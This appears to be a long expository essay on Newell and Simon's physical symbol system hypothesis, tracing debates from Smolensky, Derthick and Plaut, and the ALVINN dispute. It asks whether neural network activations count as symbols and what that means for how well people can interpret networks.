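# Symbols, signals and interpretability: what the physical symbol system hypothesis says about reading a neural network

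## What Newell and Simon meant by a symbol

The physical symbol system hypothesis is that general intelligence needs a machine that holds patterns which stand for things, builds those patterns into larger structures, and runs processes that turn some structures into others. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University gave the hypothesis its best-known statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, delivered in October 1975 and published in March 1976. By then they had spent twenty years writing programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. Their approach, now called symbolic AI, dominated the field for decades.

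Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, look like a different sort of machine because they compute with long lists of numbers. People often infer that an outsider can look inside a symbolic system and follow what it does, but can't do the same with a neural network. A programmer who finds a variable called DOG in a program has some idea of what is going on, whereas a researcher who stops a neural network halfway through its work on a photograph of a dog finds perhaps 4,000 unlabeled numbers, beginning 0.13, −2.07, 0.55.

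The name DOG helps only the programmer, since the program would run exactly the same if the name were X7 throughout. If DOG is a symbol for the machine, in some sense that could matter to intelligence, the reason is not that it is an English word. Newell and Simon had a definite account of what makes it a symbol.

### Symbols, expressions and processes

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as part of a larger structure, called an expression or symbol structure. An expression consists of copies of symbols, called tokens, in some physical relation, such as one lying next to another. DOG CHASES CAT and CAT CHASES DOG are different expressions containing tokens of the same three symbols. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them as it runs. By "physical", Newell and Simon mean that engineers can build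 such systems out of ordinary components and that the term "symbol" covers more than the symbols people use.

The material the patterns are made of does not matter. In *Situated Action* (1993), a later defence of the idea, Vera and Simon require only that some process in the system can compare two patterns, find them alike or different, and behave differently as a result. They also warn against equating "symbolic" with "verbal", since symbol structures may designate pictures and diagrams as well as words.

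Two relations, designation and interpretation, distinguish a symbol system from one that only rearranges patterns. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can act on the object or "behave in ways dependent on the object". Newell and Simon describe this as access to the object through the expression. They use "interpretation" in a narrow sense. A system interprets an expression when the expression designates a process and the system carries out that process. The standard example is a line of stored program code.

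Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a set of course notes on the lecture, makes a good case that interpretation in Newell and Simon's sense is the central idea, though readers tend to dwell on designation. A system that can interpret its own expressions can work out the name of an action and then perform that action. It can also use its knowledge in ways no designer listed in advance, because a new procedure is just another expression to build and run.

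Designation and interpretation are not quite enough. Newell and Simon add five requirements, which they had room to mention only briefly:

1. Any symbol may designate any expression whatever. Nothing about the pattern DOG suits it to one expression rather than another. This freedom belongs to single symbols only; what a complex expression designates follows from the symbols in it and how they stand to one another.
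2. For every process the machine is capable of, there is an expression that designates it.
3. The machine has processes that can create any expression, and change any expression in any way.
4. Expressions are stable. Once made, they last until some process changes or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions the machine can hold is "essentially unbounded".

No actual device strictly meets the last of these, since every memory is finite. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) accept this in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*. They write that a system can fall short in memory or completeness without critical damage to its flexibility, but that they know of no theory of what happens to a system that only approximates the ideal. The lack of such a theory will matter for any machine that meets only some of the requirements.

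Newell and Simon were trying to define what existing general-purpose computers had in common. They remark that the system they define strongly resembles all such machines, and even more closely resembles LISP, the programming language most AI researchers used at the time.

### Designation relative to a process

In 1980 Newell, writing alone, restated the definition of designation more sharply. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021), a review of the two men's work, quotes the new version, which has three terms instead of two: X designates Y relative to a process P if what P does when it receives X depends on Y.

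Computer memory is the simplest example. It is a row of numbered cells, and each cell's number is its address. Suppose one cell contains the number 204, and cell 204 contains the number 9.

Suppose a process that follows addresses is given the input 204. It goes to cell 204 and returns the number stored there, 9. If the contents of the cell are changed to 12, the same input returns 12. What the process does with 204 therefore depends on what is in cell 204, so relative to this process, 204 designates the contents of that cell.

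If 204 goes instead to a process that adds one, the result is 205 whatever cell 204 contains. So relative to the adding process, 204 does not designate anything in that cell.

The same bits can have a third use, as an instruction. In the simple computer that Newell and colleagues describe, the left part of an instruction selects an operation, such as addition, and the right part gives the address of the cell to use. The processor executes a string of bits as an instruction if it reaches the part that decodes instructions, but treats the same string as a quantity if it reaches the arithmetic unit, so you can't tell which it is from the string alone.

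To say what a pattern in a machine's internal states stands for, we therefore have to specify which process receives it. This is easy to miss in the 1976 wording, which refers only to "the system", as if a system used each of its patterns in only one way.

The definition is also broad. Suppose 204 is a kennel's running count of its dogs, and the adding process runs whenever a new dog arrives. The sum then depends on something beyond the number, namely how many dogs were in the kennel. So 204 designates nothing at address 204, but it arguably designates a fact about the kennel, even though the machine only does arithmetic with it. Rutgers notes that the 1976 definition doesn't exclude numerical patterns either. Whether that makes every useful signal a symbol is disputed.

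Newell was not strict about how the dependence comes about. In a passage that Augusto quotes, the system first creates an expression that depends in some way on a thing. Later, when the thing may be far away, a process takes the expression and behaves according to what it records. For example, someone who writes "milk is off" on a note in the morning can read the note in the evening and avoid the milk without smelling it again.

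### From strings of ones to lists

Newell and Simon saw designation as a late addition to the idea of computing. Their history of how it was added helps to show what they were excluding.

Newell and Simon's idea of a symbol begins with formal logic. Gottlob Frege, and later Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, tried to give mathematics a secure foundation by treating proof as a game played with meaningless tokens under strict rules. The method worked because the rules did not depend on what the tokens meant. In the 1930s, Alan Turing's model of computation turned this game into a mechanism in which a small controller moves along an endless tape, reading and writing marks.

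Augusto works through a Turing machine that adds 2 and 3. The tape starts with two 1s, a blank, and three more 1s. The machine moves right, past the first two 1s, and writes a 1 over the blank. It then continues to the end of the string, steps back, erases the last 1 and halts, leaving five 1s. The answer is correct, though no mark ever led the machine to something the mark stood for. It is a person looking at the tape who takes 111 to mean three. Newell and Simon wrote that the data in systems of this type were "just strings of zeroes and ones", and the theory had no place, at least on the surface, for a symbol as something that designates.

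Turing's work contained half of what Newell and Simon meant by interpretation, because he showed that one machine could run from a written description of another. The other half came in the mid-1940s with the stored program, which sits in the same memory as the data, so the machine can operate on its own instructions. Stored programs needed hardware with more memory than ENIAC, an American electronic computer of the same period, which had only twenty registers, far too few to hold a program.

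Designation came in 1956 with list processing, which Newell and Simon developed with their colleague Cliff Shaw while trying to write intelligent programs. In a basic version, each link of a list holds two addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. To put a new item in the middle, a program changes one address and leaves everything else where it is. An item can itself be a list, so structures of any depth can grow and change as the program runs. Baffled colleagues kept asking which list finally held the bits that made up the content. Newell and Simon answered that there were no such bits, "only symbols that designated yet other symbol structures".

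In a 1980 paper, Newell recalled the rhetoric of the 1950s, when he and his allies insisted that computers manipulated symbols and that their work with numbers was incidental, though useful. Port's *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition* reproduces the passage for students.

By the end of the 1980s, the memory address had become the model for the concept of a symbol. In an ordinary computer, Newell and colleagues write, "a symbol is a memory address". Newell's 1990 definition, which Augusto sets out, describes symbols as patterns that provide access to "distal structures", meaning structures somewhere else. Newell and colleagues explain that a machine needs symbols because it cannot gather everything a computation will use in one place beforehand, since knowing exactly what to gather would require having already done the computation. The machine therefore has to use the pattern at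 hand to find and retrieve material stored elsewhere.

This account is clear and exact, but it doesn't explain how a symbol can refer to a dog. An address leads to another place in memory, and a dog isn't in memory. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that symbols provide representation inside the machine, while the computational system as a whole represents the outside world. Vera and Simon describe how that might work. When certain patterns of stimulation reach the senses, the system creates the symbol CAT in memory, which designates the animal and not the word. CAT gives access to what the system has stored about cats, and may lead to a motor symbol that designates petting one. The perceptual and motor processes give the symbols their meaning.

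Newell and Simon add that the presence of CAT does not guarantee that there is a cat, since the encoding may have gone wrong. This is awkward for a definition based on dependence, because a system that creates CAT on seeing a fox is depending on a fox. The question of what fixes the meaning of an internal pattern that can be mistaken is part of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. This difficulty hardly arises for an address such as cell 204, because the cell is there and the process either reaches it or does not.

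### A prediction about analysis

Newell and Simon then state their hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." By general intelligent action they mean action as broad in scope as human action. A system capable of it can, within some limits of speed and complexity, behave in any real situation in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings.

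"Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised further to show general intelligence. A payroll computer is not intelligent, but on this view it could become so if it were large enough and suitably organised. "Necessary" means that any system that shows general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system".

With the words "upon analysis", Newell and Simon were predicting what an investigator would find after taking an intelligent system apart. They did not claim that the system would look symbolic, or that its builder would have put symbols into it. They had in mind the human brain, which looks nothing like a list-processing program. Newell and colleagues describe its circuits as highly parallel networks of excitatory and inhibitory connections that process "continuous signals". They thought this was compatible with a symbolic mind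 because the symbols belong to a higher level of description, which the circuits make possible just as a computer's electronics make its programs possible.

Pointing out that a neural network is full of numbers therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a computer running LISP is also full of numbers at one level of description. Neural networks usually run on digital computers, which are symbol systems by this definition or very close to it, but this doesn't support the hypothesis either. The addresses in such a computer designate the cells that hold the network's numbers, which doesn't establish whether the network's own states designate dogs and combine into expressions about them.

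Newell and Simon say that the hypothesis could be false, and that they know no way to derive the link between symbols and intelligence by logic alone. They class it with what they call laws of qualitative structure, short general statements such as the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. The germ theory is an odd comparison because it allows exceptions. Many diseases have no germ, as Newell and Simon point out, and the theory survives because it helps doctors decide what sort of cause to look for. The claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence is much stronger, since one generally intelligent system without them would refute it.

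Symbols are hard to recognise, so an investigator who looks inside an intelligent system and finds none may have found a counterexample to the hypothesis, or may have used poor tools. There is also a risk of finding symbols everywhere. Newell and Simon observe that rival theories in psychology were vague enough for a reader to recast them as information processing without much difficulty, and so fit them to the hypothesis. They count this as a weakness in the rivals, but it could also be a weakness in the hypothesis, if its terms are broad enough to cover those theories.

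Newell and Simon insist that their hypothesis is about architecture. It claims that an intelligent system is itself a symbol system, which is more than claiming that a computer could imitate an intelligent system. Simulation can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because many kinds of machine can compute anything that the others can. Newell and colleagues' list of these universal systems includes an early type of neural network devised by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

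Newell and Simon cited two decades of working programs as evidence for sufficiency. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud over a problem and then wrote symbolic programs to reproduce the steps. They also argued that no competing hypothesis was specific enough to build. That argument no longer holds, since engineers now build highly capable systems using a different approach. This change also makes the claim of necessity easier to test. A researcher with access to an artificial network can record every number in it, alter one, and run it again, whereas no one can record every neuron in a person solving a puzzle.

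### Two meanings of "interpretability"

In their 1976 lecture, Newell and Simon write that the stored program "reaffirmed the interpretability of symbols". They mean that the machine can execute symbols, though a present-day AI researcher could take the phrase to mean that people can understand them. A system has interpretability in their sense if it can represent its own processes as expressions and then carry them out.

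Newell and colleagues use the word in the same way when they list "complete interpretability" among the requirements for a symbol system. The condition, which makes no reference to people, is that for any arrangement of operations there could be an expression that produces it when interpreted.

In current research, interpretability is the degree to which people can say what a system's internal states stand for and how those states produce its behaviour. Newell and Simon used the word for a system's ability to execute expressions, and a system can have either property without the other. If someone strips the comments from a program of ten million lines and replaces every name with a random string, the machine executes it as before, but a human reader will find it much harder to understand. A mechanical clock with a glass back executes no expressions, but a patient observer can work out what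 each wheel does.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply that people can understand intelligent systems. A proof that a neural network was a physical symbol system in the full 1976 sense would show that it had patterns that designate things and a way of executing those patterns, but the patterns might designate things nobody has a word for.

### How a neural network computes

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The output is called the unit's activation. A common function leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit uses this function and has weights 1.0 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.2. If its inputs are 0.5 and 2.0, the total is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the activation is 0.1. If the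 second input rises to 3.0, the total falls to −0.2 and the activation is zero.

Units come in layers. All the units in a layer receive the same incoming numbers but have different weights, and their activations together form a list, or vector. In the usual shorthand,

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the vector coming in, W is the table of all the layer's weights, b holds the biases, f is the simple function, and h is the layer's activation vector. The next layer then takes h as its input. The 4,000 numbers in the example of the photograph are a vector of this kind.

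A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. They start out random, and the program runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input. A language model, which works the same way, turns each word or word fragment into a vector of thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn rewrites these vectors and passes information between positions in the text, and the last layer produces a score for every fragment that might come next.

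Newell's 1980 definition applies to such a machine unchanged. Let X be the activation vector in some middle layer, P all the layers after it, and Y the dog in the photograph. Then X designates the dog, relative to P, if what P does with X depends on the dog. As with cell 204, we can test this by changing Y and checking whether X and the network's output change too. Almost any network that can recognise dogs will pass, but we learn little from this about whether its vectors have parts, or whether those parts recombine as the tokens in DOG CHASES CAT do.

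The common inference about symbols and networks contains two claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the other.

The first claim is that symbolic systems are understandable. Newell and Simon seem to support it when they say that neither machines nor programs are "black boxes", and that a few runs and a look at the code are enough to find the flaw in a theorem prover. But the reason they give is that people designed these artifacts, not that the artifacts contain symbols. Design and symbols went together in 1976, but a training procedure could in principle produce a symbolic system that nobody designed. Newell was also more guarded later, when he and his colleagues found it fairly easy to understand a given architecture but difficult to see what behaviour follows from it, because the programs it runs lie on top of it. Testing the first claim requires looking at large symbolic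 systems and at the people who try to follow them.

The second claim is that networks cannot be understood because they are subsymbolic. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky brought this word into use for systems whose working parts are finer than whole concepts. Testing the claim requires examining actual networks to see whether their internal states stand for anything, whether those states combine systematically, and whether people can say what they stand for. A network can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, it might encode "dog" and "chases" distinctly but have no consistent way of marking who is chasing whom.

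## Where the line between symbols and numerical signals falls

The argument that nobody can understand a neural network because it is subsymbolic relies on a boundary between symbols and the numbers a network computes with. Researchers have put that boundary in several places, so they can agree about every weight and activation in a network and still disagree about whether it contains symbols.

### Finer than words

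Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set out what he called the subsymbolic paradigm. Connectionism is the practice of modelling the mind with networks of simple units, and Smolensky wanted to state exactly how one version of it departed from the tradition of Newell and Simon.

Smolensky observes that a symbol in that tradition both refers to something outside the system (its semantic role) and is the item that the system's processes copy, compare and rearrange (its syntactic role). In a program, for example, DOG stands for dogs and is also what the program moves from one list to another.

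A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit in a network. It differs from a symbol such as DOG in what it stands for and in the operations applied to it. Subsymbols stand for finer features than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task. One unit might respond to fur and another to a certain curve of the back, and both might also be active for cats, so only a pattern over many units represents a dog. The network multiplies subsymbols by weights and adds up the results. A symbolic program can fetch an item from memory in one step, while a network may need many small numerical steps to do the same.

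On Smolensky's account, subsymbols have meanings. He writes that the numerical variables "correspond semantically to fine-grained features", so using "subsymbolic" to mean "meaningless" departs from his definition. Subsymbols have finer-grained meanings than symbols do, and what counts as fine-grained depends on the task. A unit that tracks the texture of fur is a subsymbol in a model of how people recognise dogs, but it would stand for an everyday concept in a model of how furriers grade pelts.

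A system can also have only one of the two differences, semantic or syntactic. A weather program works by arithmetic, but its numbers stand for temperature and pressure, which have ordinary names. Some linguists write discrete rules over features of speech sounds that few speakers have heard of. If "subsymbolic" requires both differences, neither example is a clear case.

Smolensky thinks the same network can be described at two levels. At the lower level, the network satisfies "soft" constraints, numerical preferences that can outweigh one another. At the higher level, an analyst groups subsymbols into symbols and may find that the network seems to follow hard rules, though Smolensky expects these rules to fit only approximately. He therefore disagrees with people who welcomed networks as a way for the brain to implement LISP, since a LISP program describes exactly what the computer running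 it will do, barring hardware faults.

He also acknowledged that connectionist models were "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that interest researchers who study human competence. He listed this among the practical obstacles facing the approach in 1988 and did not include it in his definition of a subsymbol.

### Rules in the machine and rules in the description

Two years earlier, Derthick and Plaut's *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?* (1986) compared actual networks with Newell and Simon's definition. They argue that whether a system is a symbol system depends on whether its formal operations act on the same items that carry meaning. It doesn't matter that the system consists of units and connections.

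In a LISP program, the things the rules govern are also the things that have meanings. The same is true of a localist network, where each unit stands for one thing. A distributed network encodes a concept as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The network's formulas still govern the units, but the meanings belong to the patterns, and there may be no formula, stated in terms of patterns, for how one affects another. Derthick and Plaut sort distributed networks into three classes according to how their patterns behave.

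Derthick and Plaut's example of a rule-based network is the one David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton built in 1985 to run a production system. A production system is a program made of if–then rules, called productions, which check a working memory for certain items and then add or delete others. Touretzky and Hinton gave each production its own set of units and connected them to the units that encode the items it matches, adds and deletes. An explanation of the network's behaviour that cites a rule therefore refers to a physical part of the network. Derthick and Plaut count this network as a symbol system in the full sense, and they joke that a "Touretzky tarpit" awaits anyone who thinks it psychologically important that the network is made of units.

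David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 past-tense network follows rules without containing any. It turns the sound of an English verb in the present tense into the sound of its past tense, such as "walk" into "walked" or "sing" into "sang". Linguists usually describe this process with a hierarchy of rules, exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. In the network, a fixed encoder spreads the sound of the verb over a large set of input units, each standing for a combination of features of neighbouring sounds. Every input unit connects to every unit in a similar output set, and a fixed decoder turns the output pattern back into a sound. Rumelhart and McClelland trained these connections on many pairs of present and past forms. According to Derthick and Plaut, the trained network handles regular and irregular verbs and properly extends the regularities to verbs that were not in its training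 data.

The network does this through many small influences, with each sound feature in the input favouring some features in the output and suppressing others. No part of the network designates the process of adding "-ed", so the network cannot copy or inspect that process or swap it for a different rule. Newell and Simon require every process of the machine to have an expression that designates it, so Derthick and Plaut exclude the network from physical symbol systems. It would fit a weaker hypothesis, that a system of rules can explain intelligence whether or not the intelligent machine contains the rules.

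While it is still learning, the same network is an example of the remaining class, networks that do not strictly follow rules. Children first learn past tenses as separate words, then overuse the regular rule and produce forms like "goed", and finally learn which verbs are exceptions. Each stage is fairly well defined, but a child between stages may use two past tenses of one verb in a single conversation. Rumelhart and McClelland's network reproduces the stages and the gradual change between them. Derthick and Plaut conclude that no adequate set of rules describes the network across that change, so it is not a symbol system even in the weaker sense.

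They raise the objection that a very large set of tiny rules, all firing in parallel, might reproduce the gradual change. They answer that as such rules multiply, it becomes hard to say what any one of them is doing, so explaining the network by rules loses its advantage over explaining it by units. This is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, and they give no figure for how well rules must fit a network before it counts as following them. Two careful people could disagree about whether a half-trained network follows a rule that predicts 97 percent of its outputs.

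Even so, their scheme is a problem for the common inference about networks, because a reader who knows only that a system is a neural network can't tell which class it belongs to. The past-tense network changes class between the middle and the end of training, though its units, wiring and arithmetic stay the same. Touretzky and Hinton's network is also made of units and connections, and it is rule-based.

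### The dispute over ALVINN

In the early 1990s the argument turned to Navlab, a robot vehicle that could drive itself through a suburban neighbourhood at 8 to 10 miles per hour and had gone faster than 40 on a highway. In one version, a neural network called ALVINN steered the vehicle. Its builders trained it on camera images of the road, paired with how a human driver was steering at the time.

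Vera and Simon used the Navlab vehicle to defend symbolic theories against "situated action", a school of thought that explains much intelligent behaviour by direct response to the surroundings, without internal symbols or plans. They classify the whole vehicle as a symbolic system that also reacts quickly. Navlab's own engineers, however, distinguished its networks from its symbolic part. In a passage that Vera and Simon quote, the engineers write that the networks were good at following roads and avoiding obstacles but could not decide to turn left to reach a goal, and that they needed "a source of symbolic knowledge" for this, which a separate program with a map supplied. In a footnote, Vera and Simon write that they believe the network is symbolic too, but they decline to argue the point there.

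Vera and Simon hold that when a stimulus sets off a nerve impulse, the impulse denotes the stimulus, and they see no reason not to call a neuron's activation a symbol. They say the same of DNA. They even count the robots of Rodney Brooks, a leading critic of symbolic AI, as symbol systems. In one of these robots, a low-level process adds up sonar readings into a single repulsive force, and the robot turns away if the force is large enough. Vera and Simon acknowledge that the information passing through the robot is "basically numerical" but still call the robot an orthodox symbol system.

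LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, a textbook chapter on the exchange, reports that several critics found this notion of a symbol too vague to be useful. Philip Agre, who had co-written one of the programs Vera and Simon reclassified, complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right". *Physical symbol systems* (1980), where Newell restated his definition of designation, hypothesizes that symbols in Newell's sense include the ones people use every day. William Clancey (1993) replies that research on situated cognition rejects the idea that structures in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create.

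Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) made the most damaging reply in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, where they wrote that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis by forcing ALVINN into it. Pomerleau had built ALVINN, and Touretzky had co-developed the network that ran a production system, so neither was hostile to networks or to symbols.

They argue that if any signal counts as a symbol, both halves of the hypothesis are safe claims. Physical symbol systems are universal machines, so with enough time and memory they can simulate a brain to any required precision, and they are sufficient for intelligence unless one is "a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Under this definition, symbols are also necessary for intelligence, because every intelligent animal has pathways that carry signals. The hypothesis then claims only that intelligence can be digitized. Few of Newell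 and Simon's opponents in AI would have denied that, and it gives an investigator no idea what to look for inside an intelligent system.

Derthick and Plaut had already argued that the sufficiency claim has content only if engineers can organise a symbol system to be intelligent without having it simulate a non-symbolic system.

*The Hearts of Symbols* (Touretzky, 1993) defines symbols as "the things whose composition produces systematic, combinatorial representations". Touretzky applies this definition to a model by Terry Regier that learned spatial words such as "above" from cartoon images. The model measured properties of two objects in a picture, including the angle of the line joining their centres of mass, and gave an output of 1 when the relation held. By Newell's definition, that output designates the relation for any process that uses it to decide what to do. Touretzky still finds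 no symbols in the model, because it cannot combine the output of the "above" detector with other parts to form a description of a scene.

On this point the critics are closer than Vera and Simon to the 1976 text, where a symbol is a pattern that can occur as part of an expression. Vera and Simon themselves first define symbols as elements that a system can form into structures. They identify neither expressions nor symbols within them in ALVINN, and they would have had to identify both to show that it was a symbol system, because it is not enough to point to something in the network that depends on the road.

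### Holding an activation vector to the definition

In 2008 the philosopher Istvan Berkeley published a paper in *Minds and Machines* on whether a network's activations are symbols. The answer differs between Newell and Simon's requirements.

The activation vector for a photograph of a dog easily passes the test of designation relative to the later layers, but it can carry information that it doesn't designate. Suppose the vector also varies with the weather in the background, but the later layers cancel out that variation. An outsider could work out the weather from the vector, but the vector doesn't designate the weather relative to the later layers, because nothing they do depends on it.

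The vector is less clearly a token of any symbol. Two photographs of one dog might give vectors beginning 0.13, −2.07, 0.55 and 0.15, −2.01, 0.57, and an exact copy of either may never occur again. Derthick and Plaut require a symbol to be a discrete, identifiable pattern. Touretzky is less strict and suggests that a symbol in a trained network is "a cluster of points in a continuous, evolving state space". He cites Jeffrey Elman's work, in which a network's pattern for an item changes with the context, whereas a mark on a Turing machine's tape has the same form everywhere.

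A cluster of vectors can be treated as a symbol if later layers respond to all the vectors in it alike and respond differently to those in other clusters. A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats may well work this way. A steering network probably does not, because a small change in its vector should produce a small change in the angle of the wheel. There would then be no natural boundary between one symbol and the next.

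Newell and Simon's requirement that any symbol may designate any expression is harder to judge. In one way a network's code is completely arbitrary. Suppose a layer computes h = f(Wx + b) and the next layer receives Vh, where V is the next layer's table of weights. If we shuffle the first layer's units with a table Π, its weights become ΠW, its biases become Πb, and its vector becomes Πh, because f acts on each number separately. If we also replace V with VΠ⁻¹, the next layer receives VΠ⁻¹Πh, which equals Vh. The first layer's vectors are reordered, but the network gives the same output for every input. If unit 17 represents fur, that assignment is therefore arbitrary, like the use of the letters D, O and G for dogs.

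But Newell and Simon were describing a freedom that a system can use while it runs. A LISP program can make X7 designate one list and then another. A trained network's weights are fixed, and they determine what each vector will lead to. The vectors also tend to be similar when the things they encode are similar, so "wolf" is nearer to "dog" than to "teapot". The past-tense network could handle new verbs because their patterns overlapped with those of verbs it had learned. A code with this property can't be arbitrary in the way names are, and without the property the network would lose much of its ability to generalise.

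Language models have more freedom of this kind. If a story's first line names a submarine Rex, a good model will treat Rex as a submarine for the rest of the story, even though Rex is usually a dog or a king in its training text. Something in the model must have taken on a new designation while its weights stayed fixed, but the behaviour alone doesn't show what that something is.

Stability divides the two kinds of network in a similar way. An image classifier overwrites its activations when it processes the next photograph. A standard language model stores vectors for the earlier words of a text and uses them as it processes later words, so they last until the text ends. But it can't revise them, and Newell and Simon wanted processes that could change any expression in any way.

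The requirement that every process have an expression, which did most to exclude the past-tense network, is also a serious obstacle for language models. A model can write out the steps of long division and then follow them, which looks very much like interpretation in Newell and Simon's sense, with the written steps as the expression. But an ordinary processor has an instruction code for each of its basic operations, and a standard language model has no equivalent for the operations of its layers. No sentence in the input makes it skip its twelfth layer or run it twice.

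Derthick and Plaut also argued that a typical network of their day could not hold an unbounded number of expressions, because it stored all its knowledge in a fixed and finite set of connections. Touretzky and Hinton's network was an exception because it could write new items into its working memory without changing its weights. A language model can similarly add to its text while its weights stay fixed, so the argument is weaker now. The text has a maximum length, but every computer's memory is also limited.

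Today's language models therefore come closer to the definition than the networks of 1986 did. But this is largely because they read and write text, which already consists of symbols, so it is weak evidence that the vectors inside them are symbols too.

### How much the definition lets in

If designation were enough to make something a symbol, almost anything would count as one, as the kennel's running count of its dogs suggested. Even the metal strip that bends with the heat in an old-fashioned thermostat designates the temperature, relative to the switch it operates. Agre's complaint is fair against anyone who defines symbols by designation alone.

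The full definition excludes the thermostat, since the strip is not part of any expression and no process builds new structures from it. It may also exclude people. Vera and Simon note that someone who recognises a face is aware of the person but not of the processes behind the recognition. If every process needs an expression that designates it, the brain must contain an expression that designates face recognition and that the brain can carry out on demand. Nobody has found such an expression, though it could be unconscious.

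Vera and Simon omit this requirement when they restate the hypothesis at the end of their article. In the restatement, the system must handle patterns of any complexity, build structures from them, store and modify the structures, connect them with the senses and muscles, and compare patterns and act on the result. The brain has a better chance of qualifying under that version. ALVINN's chances don't obviously improve, because it turned a picture of the road into a steering direction and had no evident means of building, storing or revising structures.

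Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, took a more practical view in 2007. He wrote that a computer that manipulates symbols can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like, but that describing the simulation in terms of symbols instead of signals can be "unmanageably cumbersome". Vera and Simon make a similar concession about the brain. They think it almost essential to describe events that last several hundred milliseconds in terms of symbols, but they would allow descriptions in terms of neurons for events that last a few milliseconds.

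This is sensible advice about which description to use. It also makes the line depend on how much the person giving the description knows. Describing Rumelhart and McClelland's network feature by feature would be cumbersome, but someone who had noticed that it usually adds "-ed" could describe it much more simply.

### Numbers that nobody can read

Popular accounts of the hypothesis often go further and define symbols partly by whether an observer can interpret them. They restrict symbols to patterns with a recognisable meaning, such as "dog" or "tail", and class the numbers in neural networks as signals because we can't always determine what those numbers stand for.

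Under that definition, it is circular to say that networks are hard to interpret because they process signals. It means that we can't identify what the numbers stand for because they are numbers whose meaning we can't identify. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect the next attempt to identify their meaning to fail.

The definition also makes a pattern's status change when nothing in the machine has changed. Suppose researchers discover that a certain pattern of activation tracks floppy ears, and that later layers use it to tell spaniels from terriers. Under the definition, their discovery turns the pattern from a signal into a symbol. Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, was unreadable to scholars until 1952. By the same reasoning, its signs became symbols in that year, although scribes had used them to count sheep some three thousand years earlier.

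The alternative is to define symbols by designation and composition, as Newell and Simon did, without requiring that an observer understand them. Someone then has to analyse a network to find out whether it has symbols, and in particular whether its patterns combine, a question on which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn challenged the connectionists in 1988. Nobody can therefore assume beforehand that networks lack symbols and conclude that they can't be interpreted, because only interpretation could show that the symbols are missing.

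So the word "signal" can't support the common inference. The inference is circular if a signal is defined as something humans don't understand, and if the definition instead depends on designation and composition, we don't know whether the premise is true until someone has analysed the network.

### What might still predict difficulty

A defender of the distinction can avoid both problems by using only Smolensky's syntactic difference. Without knowing what anything in a machine stands for, an engineer can check whether the machine works by multiplying and adding or by copying and matching discrete tokens. The premise is then independent of the conclusion, and the defender can predict that numerical machines will be harder to understand.

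The mismatch that Derthick and Plaut describe is a good reason to expect this. Someone who studies an unfamiliar LISP program may not know what X7 means, but can see that X7 is one item, find every place where the program uses it, and rely on it to be the same item each time. The program's operations show where the parts begin and end. In a distributed network, the operations show only units, and the meaningful parts are patterns that share those units and may, as in Elman's network, change form with the context. An investigator has to discover the parts before asking what they stand for. A defender can fairly say that this extra burden is real and has nothing to do with anyone's ignorance.

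The prediction is more limited than the inference it is meant to rescue, however, because a task that takes extra work is still possible. The reason given also applies only to distributed codes, which are one kind of numerical code. A localist network does nothing but arithmetic, yet each of its units has a meaning, so the mismatch doesn't arise. Derthick and Plaut's remark about very large sets of small rules concerns the opposite case, where the tokens are discrete but it is still hard to say what a single rule is for. The better predictor of difficulty seems to be how closely the items a machine operates on match the items that carry meaning. Training can change that match without changing the arithmetic, so the match has to be measured in each trained network.

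## Symbolic systems that people cannot follow

Readers of a symbolic program can at least see where its parts begin and end, but they still have to learn what the parts stand for and what they do together. Being able to see the parts is therefore a smaller advantage than people have in mind when they call symbolic systems understandable.

### What the names contribute

Drew McDermott accused fellow AI researchers of fooling themselves with the names in their programs in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), published the same year as Newell and Simon's lecture. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and should call it G0034 instead, then see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since listed this habit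 among the standard fallacies in thinking about AI.

McDermott was writing about programs that stored knowledge such as "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. He suggested that after renaming the second token G1073, the link "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same test, adds that the HAPPINESS token was empty too, just a bare LISP token with a suggestive English name.

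A program of three rules is enough to show the effect. Each rule checks a working memory for certain tokens and adds another.

| With English names | With arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|
| If FEVER and RASH, add MEASLES | If G1 and G2, add G3 |
| If MEASLES and NEWBORN-AT-HOME, add ISOLATE | If G3 and G4, add G5 |
| If ISOLATE, add PHONE-CLINIC | If G5, add G6 |

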